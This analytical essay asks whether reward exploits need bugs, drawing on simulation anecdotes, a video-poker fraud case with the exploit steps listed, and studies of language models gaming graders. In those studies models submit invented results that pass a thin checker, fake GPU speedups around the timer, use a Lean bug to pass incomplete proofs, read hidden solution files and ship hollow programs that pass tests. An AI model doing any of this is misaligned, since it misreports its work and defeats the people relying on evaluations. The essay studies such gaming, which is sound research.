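It is more sensible to drop the claim that an exploit must rely on a bug, and to treat reliance on a bug only as a sign of an exploit, in tasks that were meant to exclude the bug's help. Finding no bug then does not show whether a behavior is an exploit.

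It would be easy to underestimate how much this gives up.

Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in their field is that experimenters select for something other than what they intended. This is an impression rather than a count, but if it is right, anyone who checks only for bugs will miss the largest group of cases.

A second measure of success can catch some of these exploits. The Stalkers' falling win rate revealed the shield farming without anyone reading the code, and OpenAI could have recorded how often the boat finished the race. This works only if a program can measure the real goal, even if that goal is too hard to learn from directly.

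### Bugs as false assumptions

Krakovna and colleagues offer a more ambitious reply, which treats both kinds of exploit as the same problem. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which they attribute to a simulator bug. They argue that the underlying problem "isn't the bug itself but a failure of abstraction" that the agent can exploit. In this case, the designers' simplified picture of how the simulator worked was wrong. On this view, such cases can be relevant to the real world even though it has no simulator bugs.

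Krakovna and colleagues compare this with an AI system that manages real traffic. Its designers might assume that the traffic-routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security vulnerabilities, but a sufficiently clever agent might discover one. The designers would probably make this assumption without stating it, because the possibility of such a flaw never occurred to them. Krakovna and colleagues expect these oversights to become more common as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

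OpenAI assumed that a boat with a high score would have raced well, much as Sims assumed that a fast swimmer would have pushed against the water. Both believed that the agent could not score well without doing the task. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use "task specification" to include the training environment as well as the reward.

This is the best explanation of why the two kinds of exploit feel alike, but it can't replace the bug test, because false assumptions also lie behind good surprises. The designers of the corridor battle wrongly assumed that agents would need to block the passage, but the ambush was still a legitimate win. Krakovna and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to separate good surprises from bad ones. They place surprises on a spectrum, with AlphaGo's 37th move at the good end and a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one at the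 bad end. The arm's reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down.

Merging the two kinds also hides which exploits would still work outside the simulator. A robot that slides because of faulty physics will probably not slide in a laboratory, but a tall robot will still fall over there. A more accurate simulator therefore fixes only the first problem. The traffic system is a harder case because its bug would be in the real infrastructure, and the exploit would keep working until somebody fixed the bug.

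Bugs are also easier to look for. A programmer can compare code with its specification before running any agent, and a fault found in a shared physics engine is worth reporting to all its users. Designers have no similar reference for finding possibilities that nobody considered.

### Where the repair goes

The distinction still helps researchers decide whether to repair the environment, as they usually do with a bug, or the reward.

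OpenAI's suggestions for avoiding cases like the boat all concern how an agent learns what people want, and none involves correcting CoastRunners. The agent could imitate human players, who nearly all try to finish the course. People could judge its attempts, and even a little of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or it could train on many racing games and infer that finishing usually matters. OpenAI warned that this last method could also go wrong, since an agent trained on games with small penalties for leaving the road might take the same risk where the stakes were higher.

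A fix to a reward is also harder to check than a fix to a bug. After correcting a collision fault, a programmer can replay the same collision and see whether the creature still flies into the air. But a new reward may have a different loophole, as Peter Krcah found when he bred creatures to jump. According to Lehman and colleagues, he first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that stood still.

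Krcah then scored each creature on the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times as high. They had evolved into long poles with heavy heads. Each one kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air. Measuring whichever block was lowest at each moment would have closed this loophole, but there may have been others.

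Although the repair usually matches the problem, some reward exploits can be prevented without changing the reward. Sims let his creatures collapse before he began measuring their speed, so they no longer profited from falling over. This changed the trial rather than the scoring formula. *JaxMARL* (2023) describes a simplified version of the StarCraft benchmark that has no shields and gives the affected units extra health to compensate. This makes shield farming impossible with the same reward, although the designers removed shields only for simplicity. They reasoned that shields recharge only after ten seconds out of combat and so would rarely recover during a short battle, but the Stalkers' results suggest that agents can stay out of combat long enough to recharge.

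Samvelyan and colleagues forbid researchers who use the original benchmark from changing the game's mechanics during evaluation, and strongly discourage them from tuning the reward separately for each battle, because either would make results hard to compare. But they rank algorithms by win rate, so agents get no credit in the published comparison for farming shields at the expense of winning.

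## Who decides what counts as a bug

William Punch's team and the physicists working with them used a genetic algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon, and the search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists blamed the genetic algorithm, while Punch's team blamed the physics model.

Both had a point. Lehman and colleagues describe the physicists' model of the forces between carbon atoms as well vetted. The physicists were hoping for something like a buckyball, which is a hollow cage of carbon atoms, so they had presumably checked the model on arrangements that carbon might really form. Some respectable formulas give absurd answers outside that range. One is the Buckingham potential, a standard formula for the energy of two atoms a distance r apart:

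E(r) = A e^(−Br) − C/r⁶

A, B and C are positive numbers that depend on the kind of atom. The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. The formula works well at ordinary distances, but as r approaches zero, the repulsion levels off at A while the attraction grows without limit, so two atoms in the same place have an infinitely low energy. People who use the formula know this and keep the atoms apart. Lehman and colleagues don't say which model the physicists used, but any search for low energy would favour a flaw like this one.

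A physicist and a programmer can both be telling the truth when the first says that such a formula does what it is meant to do and the second replies that a program for scoring carbon structures should reject two atoms in one place. The code doesn't show which of them is right, so somebody has to decide what the model was for.

The same collection includes two similar cases in which nobody seems to have blamed a bug. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved an optical system that performed twice as well as designs earlier researchers had thought were probably the best possible. It met all the formal requirements, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer helped evolve maps of underground rock that scored very highly on a standard geological criterion, but an expert declared that nobody with the smallest experience of seismic data could accept them. In all three cases,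 the experts had left out a requirement that seemed too obvious to mention. Only the carbon case led to an argument about faulty code, perhaps because each side had supplied a program and could blame the other's.

### The programmer's word

A program is faulty if it doesn't do what it was meant to do, so the programmer seems the natural judge. The programmer may be the only person who knows whether an unusual number in the code was a typo or deliberate.

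But the right programmer can be hard to find. Warren Davis, who thought the blinking cubes in Q*bert looked wrong, had worked on the arcade game, not the Atari version. Research code has the same problem. Gymnasium is a widely used library of environments for reinforcement learning, and its simulated robots date from around 2012. One of them is a two-legged robot that has to learn to walk forwards. According to the version history in the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* documentation, the robot's left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9 in versions 2 to 4. With the same weight on each foot, the right one would start to slide at less than half the sideways force needed to move the left.

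The difference in friction is probably a mistake, since people normally build a walking robot with two matching feet. But a designer could also have wanted to test whether an agent could cope with one slippery foot. The version history gives the two numbers without a reason, and it uses the word "bug" for a different fault in the same list but not for this one. Calling the friction a bug is therefore a guess, though a good one, about what someone working on the model intended more than a decade ago.

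Even a programmer who can be asked may never have had an intention about the case in question. Presumably nobody had considered what Feldt's simulator should do with a force too large to store. If Feldt had asked its programmer afterwards, the programmer would surely have called the zero a mistake, and everyone would have agreed. In a less clear case, such as the twitching swimmers, a programmer who answers afterwards is making a new decision about the program rather than reporting an old one.

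Programmers also have an interest in what gets called a bug. They are more comfortable saying that a model was used outside its range than that it was wrong, and a company that loses money through its own software has good reason to call the cause a bug.

### Judging by the repair

When an experimenter finds a strange solution, their choice of fix can be used to decide whether it exploited a bug. Dharna and colleagues apply this test to StarCraft agents that ran out of bounds. The researchers changed the boundary. If they had penalised the agents instead, Dharna and colleagues would have blamed the reward.

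The reward was not obviously flawed, however. According to Jakob Foerster, the behaviour appeared in early experiments without reward shaping, before the agents received extra points for damage. If so, the agents earned their reward for winning battles, and their side did win. Comparing the agents' score with their win rate, which exposed the agents that farmed shields, would not have revealed a problem here. The researchers objected because they wanted to train agents that could command the soldiers themselves, but neither the reward nor the boundary included a requirement about who did the fighting.

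The repair may reflect which code the experimenters could change more than where the fault lay. Researchers who write a wrapper around a commercial game can easily alter the wrapper, but usually not the game. If the experimenters had been able to change StarCraft itself, they might have switched off the built-in player instead. This third repair for the same behaviour would have suggested that the fault lay in the game.

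To stop hiders from running away for ever behind a wall, the researchers both enclosed the play area and penalised agents that left it. Dharna and colleagues suppose that the penalty was a backup in case agents got past the new walls. That was sensible engineering, especially since some hiders later pushed ramps through the walls, but making both repairs does not clearly show where the fault lay.

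A repair also can't help with the main question, because experimenters make it after deciding they don't like the solution. They left box surfing in the finished game, so there is no repair to classify, and the lack of one doesn't show whether the physics was sound.

The people who run an experiment and those who later write about it sometimes judge it differently. Batra and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with a method that looks for as many different ways of moving as possible. Such simulations usually end a trial when the robot's torso drops too low. The researchers removed this rule to see what would happen, and the robot immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground. This surprised them because they had thought a gait without foot contact made no sense, but it was the kind of unusual movement they were looking for. Dharna and colleagues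 later listed the robot among agents that exploited bugs in a physics engine, though their account doesn't identify an error in the engine and the experimenters had removed the torso rule on purpose.

### Faults that maintainers keep

When many researchers share an environment, the people who maintain it have some authority over what counts as correct, and they may decide to keep a fault they know about. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announces a fifth version of the library's robots and estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used them. The new version corrects several faults besides the one in the walker's feet.

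One bug concerns a bonus for staying healthy. The walker is supposed to earn one point per step while its torso is between 0.8 and 2 metres high and leans no more than one radian (about 57 degrees). Older versions gave the bonus even outside these limits. By default a trial ends as soon as the walker leaves them, so the bug should have added only one point per trial, while a walker that stays up for a full trial earns 1,000. Even so, the maintainers report that correcting it made agents learn faster.

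Another correction concerns a penalty for large contact forces, which is meant to discourage a robot from slamming into the ground. In the affected environments, the penalty was always zero, so an agent that stamped its way forwards would have depended on the bug for part of its score.

The maintainers did not correct the old versions. Farama Foundation keeps them available so that researchers can reproduce earlier results. This is reasonable, because a new algorithm's score is hard to compare with an old one's if somebody has changed the environment in between. But it also changes what counts as a fault. Once people use version 4 as a fixed point of comparison, it is supposed to behave as it always has. A programmer who gave its walker two matching feet without telling anyone would spoil the comparison, and other researchers would rightly call the change a bug.

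Two researchers can therefore run the same faulty code and judge the same stamping robot differently. A researcher comparing algorithms on version 4 can accept the result, because the published environment never penalized stamping and every algorithm had the same opportunity to use it. Another researcher, who wants a controller for a real machine, has to reject it because stamping would damage the machine. In the first case, the agent's success depends on a bug and the task-setter accepts it, so relying on a bug is not enough to make a behavior an exploit.

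Freezing a version works only if the software it depends on stays the same too. In its documentation for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Farama Foundation warns that contact forces in version 3 and earlier may always be zero with newer releases of the software that connects the robot to its physics engine. It recommends using an older release. The agent observes these forces, and GitHub users pointed out that 84 of the 111 numbers describing the robot's situation were always zero. One user argued that the task might be harder because the agent had less information, and that results from different releases were not comparable. Researchers who reported scores on "Ant version 3" could therefore have been working on different tasks.

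Maintainers are good judges of whether an environment has changed, but that doesn't settle whether a solution does what somebody wants. They kept the slippery foot for the sake of old results, so their decision doesn't show how they think robots should walk.

### Players, users and the word "bug"

The people who use a program most may know its behaviour better than its developers do. Atari players had banned the jumping trick in Q*bert from a high-score competition years before researchers gave two different accounts of how it worked.

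Players sometimes decide instead that a bug is part of the game. In the 1991 fighting game Street Fighter II, a player with good timing could follow one blow with another before the opponent recovered. The developers had not planned this, but they noticed it before release and left it in, and later fighting games treated such combinations as a central skill. Players today would accuse a designer who removed them of breaking the game. An agent that learned to chain blows together would have been relying on a bug in an early test version, but using a standard technique in a sequel.

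For many video games, speedrunners, who compete to finish as fast as possible, avoid choosing whether to allow glitches by keeping two rankings. One allows almost any trick possible in the game, and the other, usually called "glitchless", forbids glitches. The same run can be excellent in the first and invalid in the second. Someone still has to decide which tricks count as glitches. Communities have found that a rule saying only "no bugs" is not enough, so they typically list the forbidden techniques and revise the list as players find new ones.

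Software projects offer better evidence of how loosely people use the word. Most projects keep a public list of issues, and whoever reports an issue labels it as a bug, a feature request, or something else. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, checked 7,401 reports that developers had marked as fixed in five open-source Java projects. Herzig read every report and its discussion, looked at the code change if the problem was still unclear, and chose a category by fixed rules. Just then classified the 3,093 reports that Herzig thought had the wrong label, without knowing which category Herzig had chosen. They disagreed about 340 and settled those together.

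About a third of the reports filed as bugs turned out to be something else:

| What the reports filed as bugs were | Share |
|---|---|
| Bugs | 66.2% |
| Improvements to existing features | 9.0% |
| Problems with documentation | 5.1% |
| Requests for new features | 3.9% |
| Tidying of code without changing what it does | 2.8% |
| Other tasks, such as work on tests | 13.0% |

The share of mislabelled bugs ranged from 25 per cent in one project to 41 per cent in another. By contrast, fewer than 3 per cent of the feature requests were really bugs. Herzig and colleagues suspect that users call anything that disappoints them in the software a bug. Issue trackers often select "bug" by default, and developers have little reason to correct the label after solving the problem. The researchers add that developers also disagree about what a bug is.

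Herzig and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, because Just did not recheck the reports that Herzig thought had the right label. But the figures could still be too high, because Just knew that Herzig had already judged each of the 3,093 rechecked reports to be mislabelled, and this may have made it easier to agree.

A bigger difficulty is that Herzig and colleagues also classified issues by the work developers had to do to resolve them. In one case, users of the web server Tomcat complained that it ignored a setting. The documentation had misspelled the setting's name, the developers corrected the documentation, and the report counted as a documentation problem. If they had instead changed the program to accept the misspelled name, the same complaint might well have counted as a bug.

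One of the rules in Herzig and colleagues' study classes a change as an improvement rather than a bug fix if it makes an existing feature match its specification or documentation, although engineers usually define a bug as a failure to match the specification. Herzig and colleagues acknowledge that other rules would give other results. Their study is therefore good evidence that people file reports under "bug" carelessly, but the figure of a third partly depends on the study's rules. If a researcher finds a suspicious solution and then discovers that somebody has reported the relevant behaviour as a bug, the label is a reason to read the report, but only weak evidence that the behaviour is a bug.

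### A bug at the casino

Courts sometimes have to decide whether people may keep what they gained through faulty software. In 2009 a gambler named John Kane found a bug in the Game King, a popular video-poker machine, and used it with a friend, Andre Nestor. The Laboratorium's *Computer Crime Law Goes to the Casino* (2013) quotes a description of the method:

1. Play one version of poker at the lowest stake, for example $1 a credit, until a hand wins a large amount, such as $820.
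2. Switch to another version and play until any hand wins.
3. Put in more money, leave that version, and raise the stake to the maximum, such as $10 a credit.
4. Return to the first version, where the old win is still showing, and cash out. The machine calculates the win again at the new stake and pays $8,200.

The manufacturer issued a patch as soon as it understood the method, and nobody seriously argued that the video poker machine was supposed to behave this way. The dispute was over whether using the bug was a crime. According to Ifrah Law's *Taking Advantage of a Video Poker Glitch Can Land you in Jail*, federal prosecutors charged both men in January 2011 with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and with computer fraud. The computer fraud charge required that they had exceeded their authorised access to the machine.

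The defence argued that the software set the limits, so whatever it let a player do was authorised. A magistrate judge largely agreed and recommended dismissing the computer-fraud charge. The judge compared the program to a dealer who enforces the rules at a card table and wrote that "the software acts as the gatekeeper". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Magistrate Judge Concludes That Fraud Scheme Using Video Poker Machine Falls Outside* (2012) tentatively supports the result but points out that if the software is the gatekeeper, anything a person manages to do with a computer is authorised, and nobody can ever break the law against unauthorised access. Prosecutors later dropped the computer-fraud charge and then moved to dismiss the rest of the indictment, so no trial settled the question.

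The Laboratorium compares Kane with an Australian named Kennison, who withdrew $200 from a cash machine after closing his account. The machine was offline, so it could not check the account. The bank had programmed it to pay up to $200 when offline to anyone with a card and the right PIN. Kennison argued that the bank had therefore consented. The High Court of Australia disagreed, saying that "the machine could not give the bank's consent", and upheld his conviction for larceny.

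The two results are the reverse of what the bug test would suggest. Kennison was convicted although the program he used worked as the bank had designed it, while Kane went free after using an undoubted bug. This is only weak evidence about exploits in general, because the cases fell under different laws in different countries, and the American case depended on the scope of a statute about computer access. The Volokh Conspiracy described Nestor's conduct as sounding like ordinary theft or fraud under state law. Still, the cases show that the people who can say whether a program has a bug can be different from those who decide whether a particular use of it is acceptable. The manufacturer could say that the Game King had a bug, but it could not decide whether Kane had committed a crime. Similarly, a physics engine's developers may know for certain that it has a fault, but only the people who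 set a task can say whether they accept a solution that exploits the fault.

The Laboratorium also proposes a standard based on what a reasonable player would have understood the casino and the programmers to be allowing, rather than on anyone's private wishes. Casinos regret letting people count cards at blackjack, for example, but counting cards in one's head is legal. Kennison knew that people use cash machines to withdraw money they have deposited. Kane presumably knew that a poker player can't raise the stake after winning the hand.

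This standard prevents a program's owner from inventing a rule after a loss. It is harder to apply to an optimiser. Nobody had communicated any rules to Sims's creatures, and they could not have understood a rule that the simulator did not enforce. The standard makes more sense for an AI system that receives written instructions and can be expected to interpret them, though someone would still have to decide how much the system should infer from what the instructions leave out.

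### Is the test circular?

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues imagined an agent that exploits a programming error in its reward function to get a very high reward. They remarked that, from the agent's point of view, the error is not a bug but simply how the environment works, and exploiting it is as valid as any other strategy. Dharna and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from their anecdotes, in which agents treat every quirk of their world as a legitimate resource.

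The remark is correct about optimisers, and it leads to an objection to the bug test. The distinction between a bug and a feature is "a social fact, not a technical one", as The Laboratorium puts it. Written out, the objection runs as follows:

1. The test is supposed to identify exploits without relying on a judgement about what people intended.
2. Code is faulty only if it departs from what somebody intended it to do.
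3. So nobody can apply the test without a judgement about what people intended.

The objection shows that the test only moves the question of intention from the task to the code. This doesn't always make the test circular, because what a programmer wanted from a collision routine differs from what a researcher wanted from a jumping creature. The test becomes circular when the only evidence that the code is faulty is that somebody dislikes the solution. If Punch's physicists had called their model sound until the atoms landed on one another, and then called it faulty for that reason alone, they would only have been restating their objection to the result.

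Intentions about code are often easier to establish than intentions about tasks. Programmers write manuals, comments and tests, often years before anyone runs an optimiser on the program, and records written that early can't be a reaction to the optimiser's solution. They also tend to cover something narrow. The walker's documentation defines "healthy" by a range of heights and angles, so anyone can compare these numbers with the code and find that the bonus went to robots outside the range, without needing an opinion about what good walking looks like. In CoastRunners, by contrast, OpenAI had only assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race.

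Independent rules, like documentation, can show that a machine has a bug. Long before the Game King existed, poker players could not change the stakes of a hand after winning it, so a person could have known that the machine was faulty without asking who lost money. But the version of poker that Kane played, Triple Double Bonus Poker, existed only on Game King machines, and The Laboratorium asks why it shouldn't work the way the machines played it. Most people would answer that it is still a kind of poker, but that answer relies on what players expect, not on a written rule.

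The reply fails more seriously if the record was written after the program, or if it only describes what the program does. The version history that gives two friction values for the walker is accurate, so the old code matches it, but the feet are probably still wrong. Documentation also leaves cases out, and optimisers are especially likely to find them, because people write about the situations they expect. Someone writing a manual for a model of carbon has no reason to mention what happens when sixty atoms share one point.

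The reply that we can look at the code fails most completely when the code defines the task. A collision routine serves many purposes, and its programmer may never have heard of the experiment, so we can ask what the routine was meant to do without asking what the experimenters wanted. But the carbon model supplied the score, so asking what it was meant to do means asking which structures the physicists wanted to find, which is the question the test was supposed to avoid.

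Researchers can reduce this problem by writing down, before the search begins, what they would reject. The physicists could have required every pair of atoms to stay at least one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) apart, which is shorter than any ordinary bond between carbon atoms. A program that allowed closer pairs would then have been faulty by a standard both teams had accepted in advance. But after their patch ruled out atoms on top of one another, the next search produced low-energy structures that broke a different law, which nobody had thought to write down either.

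## Faulty graders and learned simulators

The physicists who worked with Punch had written down too little of what they would reject. People who train language models usually write down more. Before training a model to write code, they supply a grader that runs each submitted program, compares its output with a reference, and perhaps times the run. The bug test should work well here, because a grader's purpose is narrow, its code is often short, and somebody wrote it before the optimiser produced anything.

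A grader without bugs can still give high marks to worthless work. NIST, the US standards agency, advises that scoring functions in AI evaluations must "capture the evaluator's intent" as well as resist gaming. A program can run exactly as written without doing either of these things.

### Wrong marks and too few checks

Suppose a grader is meant to run a sorting program on five lists and compare every number in each result with the right answer. The grader has a bug if a coding mistake makes it compare only the first number. Even if the grader works as intended, a submission could pass by storing the answers to those five lists. In that case the grader has no bug, because it ran the checks its author intended, but there were too few of them.

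*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives an example of such a thin check. An agent had to prepare data, train a model on it and report the model's accuracy. The checker confirmed that the report contained three numbers and that a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of 13 language models in the study, read the checker's code, inferred that the checker never opened the file, and submitted invented numbers and an empty file, which passed. Thaman caught this by recomputing the results on hidden data.

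More tests help, up to a point. If a program gives wrong answers on a fraction p of inputs, its chance of passing n random tests is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A program that is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs passes five tests about 95 per cent of the time, but passes 1,000 tests only about once in 23,000 tries. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 random inputs because they found the usual five insufficient. But adding more tests won't expose a program that fails only on a kind of input the tests never include.

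No finite list of tests can guarantee that a program sorts every possible list. If thin graders were called faulty because they were supposed to accept only correct programs, every grader that relies on such tests would be faulty, just as every simulator would be if its specification were perfect physics.

The sorting program with five stored answers has a bug, since it was supposed to sort any list. But that bug is in the solution, and the bug test concerns faults in what the solution interacts with.

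### Programs that beat the clock

Li and colleagues trained a language model to speed up programs for graphics processors (GPUs), using 250 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark. The reward was a reference program's running time divided by that of the model's version.

A GPU takes its work from queues. KernelBench's timing code recorded the time on the main queue before a program started and again when that queue finished. Some generated programs opened extra queues and put work there, so the timing ended while the GPU was still computing.

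Li and colleagues found that 82 of the 250 programs (32.8 per cent) did this, which produced a false overall speedup of 18 times. If that figure is the average for all 250, and the other programs averaged about three times, the 82 must have averaged nearly 50. Changing the model's instructions was not enough to stop it, so the researchers had to keep the timer running until every queue had finished. After this and other repairs, the average speedup was 3.12 times and the median 1.42.

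The bug test works well here. The timing code was supposed to measure how long a program took, but it recorded a shorter time because it didn't handle extra queues. Fixing the timing code removes the false speedup without changing the submitted program.

Another trick in the same experiment is harder to attribute to a bug. Some programs saved their results and returned them when a later input occupied the same place in memory. The saved answers were wrong for the new inputs, but the grader tolerated small differences and accepted a few of them. Graders need some tolerance because two correct programs can round differently. The published instructions to the model forbid saved results, so the trick breaks a written rule even though it doesn't require any code to malfunction.

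Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had trouble with both bugs and tests that checked too little. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster GPU programs. Outsiders could not confirm the speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a news article, quotes the company blaming "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which could sometimes let the system skip the correctness check. This kind of fault can occur if, for example, a grader leaves the right answer in memory where a submitted program can read and return it.

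Sakana's researchers later examined KernelBench itself. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), they found programs with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Some of these programs stored outputs for particular inputs or relied on assumptions about the numbers in the test. When the researchers excluded the flawed tasks, the average reported speedup across 200 tasks fell from 3.13 to 1.49. Storing an output doesn't require a malfunction in the grader. *Kevin* (2025) describes another trick that doesn't require one, in which a model that was supposed to write its own GPU program called the reference program instead, so the output matched.

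*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later GPU benchmark, published counts that allow a rough estimate of how many exploits involve a bug. It rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent of the total. The last column below is a judgement based on how each trick works.

| Trick | Submissions | Does it need a bug in the grader? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than the task required | 259 | No, the tolerance was too loose |
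| Replacing the timing functions with ones that report short times | 134 | Disputable |
| Putting work on queues that the clock ignored | 100 | Yes |
| Saving the output of the correctness check and replaying it during timing | 67 | No, the grader reused its inputs |
| Other tricks | 29 | Unclear |

(The figure of 29 depends on the assumption that the benchmark counted each submission once.) The ignored queues account for 17 per cent of the rejected submissions, or 40 per cent if the replaced timing functions are included. A security engineer would probably call the ability to replace those functions a vulnerability, but the programming language may simply have allowed one piece of code to replace another's functions. Either way, someone who looked only for bugs would have missed most of the cheating.

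### Proofs with a gap

Mathematical proofs might seem safer because a computer can check every step. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its kernel, a small core program, checks them. A user can leave a gap in an unfinished proof by inserting a placeholder, and Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete.

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that the larger version of their model solved 49 of 658 university competition problems. Surprisingly, a much smaller version solved 13 that the larger one had not. Ren and colleagues noticed that the smaller model often used a particular technique for handling the sizes of finite sets, and they presented this as a skill discovered by reinforcement learning.

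Lean users began to doubt the proofs within a day. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a forum discussion that Jiang (2025) started, Wang Jingting pointed out that two of the published examples seemed to prove nothing substantial. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, summarised what had gone wrong:

1. The proof used a search command that inserts a placeholder when it can't finish the job.
2. Together with a certain change in the types of the objects involved, this triggered a bug in Lean's front end, the part that processes what the user writes.
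3. The old version of Lean that DeepSeek used gave no warning about the placeholder and never sent the proof to the kernel.
4. DeepSeek's grader saw no complaint and accepted the proof.

At least three proofs relied on this bug, including two competition proofs by the smaller model. Rute found it especially suspicious that the technique for set sizes also produces the required change of type, so at least part of the new skill may have been a way of triggering the bug. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) count the same three proofs and say that the bug affected versions of Lean before 4.20.0.

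In the discussion that Jiang started, people agreed that Lean had a bug but disagreed about what kind. Rute at first called it a soundness bug. Patrick Massot objected that this term applies specifically to the kernel, which had never received the proof. Eric Wieser called it a user-interface bug, and did not think the absence of a warning was a reliable sign of a complete proof anyway.

If Wieser was right, DeepSeek's grader also checked too little. According to Rute, a standard command that lists a theorem's assumptions would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that the theorem didn't exist. Either fixing the bug in Lean or adding this check at DeepSeek would have stopped the false proofs.

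*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) attributes another of the smaller model's proofs to the same bug, but the evidence doesn't quite fit. When the researchers ran the command that lists a theorem's assumptions, Lean found the theorem and listed the placeholder among them. According to Rute, a proof that triggers the bug never becomes a theorem that Lean can find. More probably, Lean handled this placeholder normally, and the grader ran too few checks and accepted the proof because it had compiled.

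Lean can also check a proof correctly when the problem is misstated. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of problems that people had translated from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, along with later versions of those collections. They found 398 defects that a computer could confirm, such as false theorems and contradictory assumptions. Any statement can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so a prover can "solve" such a problem without doing the intended mathematics.

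These mistranslations are bugs even in the narrow sense, because the original problem came first and serves as a written specification that the Lean version fails to match. A prover that uses one has found an exploit, although it proved the statement it received and nobody would reasonably blame it.

A faulty grader can also reject right answers. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, includes some whose tests contradict their instructions, for example by expecting a zero where the instructions require positive integers. An honest program fails these tests, while one that stores the expected answers passes. Access to the expected answers makes this cheating possible, and an agent could store them just as easily if they were right. The faulty tests are only an obstacle to honest work, like the dead motor in the OSCAR-6 arm. The program still appears to depend on the bug,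 because correcting the tests would make its stored answers wrong and lower its score. Cheating was much more common on problems with ambiguous instructions or tests, presumably because honest work so rarely succeeded.

### Bugs planted on purpose

Experimenters can avoid arguments over whether something is a bug by putting it there themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* adds a small imitation file system to text versions of well-known games. Agents can look through the files without using up a turn, and in five games the files include source code with a planted bug:

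- In Wordle, the game fills up a guess of fewer than five letters with letters from the secret word.
- In the Tower of Hanoi, a player can put a larger disc on a smaller one.
- In the 15-puzzle, a player can swap any two neighbouring tiles.
- In Sudoku, a player can enter zeros, which the game ignores when it checks for a win.
- In Minesweeper, revealing an open square a second time gives away the positions of the mines.

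The researchers also planted loopholes that don't involve faulty code, such as the hidden solution files. In two-player games, one file contains the opponent's private instructions, and another lets the agent add text to what the opponent reads.

Each of the 12 models tested had five attempts at every game, with three rounds per attempt. On average, the models used a planted bug in 34.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 12.7 per cent for the solution files, 17.5 per cent for reading the opponent's instructions and 3.8 per cent for altering what the opponent read. The rate for bugs ranged from 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 50 per cent for Qwen3.6-plus. These samples are small, with five games and at most 25 attempts per model. In a separate experiment, explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them but did not eliminate them.

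Reading the solution reliably helped models win. Some of the planted bugs also clearly raised the win rate, but others had little effect or helped only some models, perhaps because a model could see the fault without seeing how to win with it. These results compare rounds in which a model cheated with rounds in which it did not, rather than the same round with and without the bug. Models cheated more when the games were harder, so they may have turned to the bugs in rounds they would otherwise have lost. If so, the comparison understates how much the bugs helped. The researchers have the unmodified games, so they could measure dependence on the bugs properly by replaying the winning moves on those games.

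Designers can plant a bug by taking a game whose rules are known, changing it in a particular place, and recording the change before any agent plays. Because they identify the bug before seeing any solution, they avoid the circularity in some uses of the bug test, where people call code faulty merely because they dislike a solution.

The bug test doesn't settle what else an agent may do. The standard instructions required agents to follow the rules of the game but did not specify how they could use the files. In one game of Wordle, Gemini 3.1 Pro in effect applied the bug test to itself. It decided against the short-word bug because it broke the rules, then looked for where the game stored the secret word, an exploit that didn't need a bug.

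### Hollow programs

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected loopholes that nobody had planted. They took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks in which agents type commands into a computer, and told models to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task as intended. They confirmed that 331 of the tasks could be passed this way. The collection contains 3,632 successful exploits by three models, each with a record of the agent's actions, called a trajectory.

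The largest category, with 2,243 trajectories or 62 per cent of the total, consists of programs that pass the tests but implement no real logic. The share that relied on bugs could be more or less than the other 38 per cent. A trajectory can belong to several categories (the counts for the 11 categories add up to 6,447, or nearly 1.8 per trajectory), so an agent that tampered with the computer's own software may also be among the 2,243. And many of the other categories don't suggest a bug either, such as the one for solutions that satisfy the letter of the instructions but not their intent, which has 849 trajectories.

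Three categories seem the most likely to involve faulty code:

| What the agent did | Trajectories |
|---|---|
| Replaced or altered system programs or standard software | 428 |
| Changed data that the tests also used | 322 |
| Manipulated timers, counters or scores | 236 |

Together, these cover between 428 trajectories (12 per cent of the collection), if they overlap as much as possible, and 986 (27 per cent), if none overlap.

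Even this range is only a rough guide to how much the bug test would catch. An agent with permission to replace a system program can do so without anything malfunctioning, so 12 per cent may be too high. On the other hand, the categories describe the agent's behaviour, not the state of the tests, so some of the hollow programs may have passed because a programmer mistyped a test. The bug test would catch those. To get an accurate figure, somebody would have to compare the tests for all 331 tasks with the tasks' instructions.

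Nor do the numbers show how often models cheat unprompted.

Bercovich and colleagues add that the exploits are specific to individual tasks rather than to the software that runs all the tasks, so no single fix would remove many of the exploits.

### The fireballs that never formed

People wrote the rules of all these environments as code. In a learned simulator, a neural network predicts the next state of the world from the current state and the agent's action. Programmers write the procedure that trains the network, but nobody writes a rule for how, say, a fireball moves.

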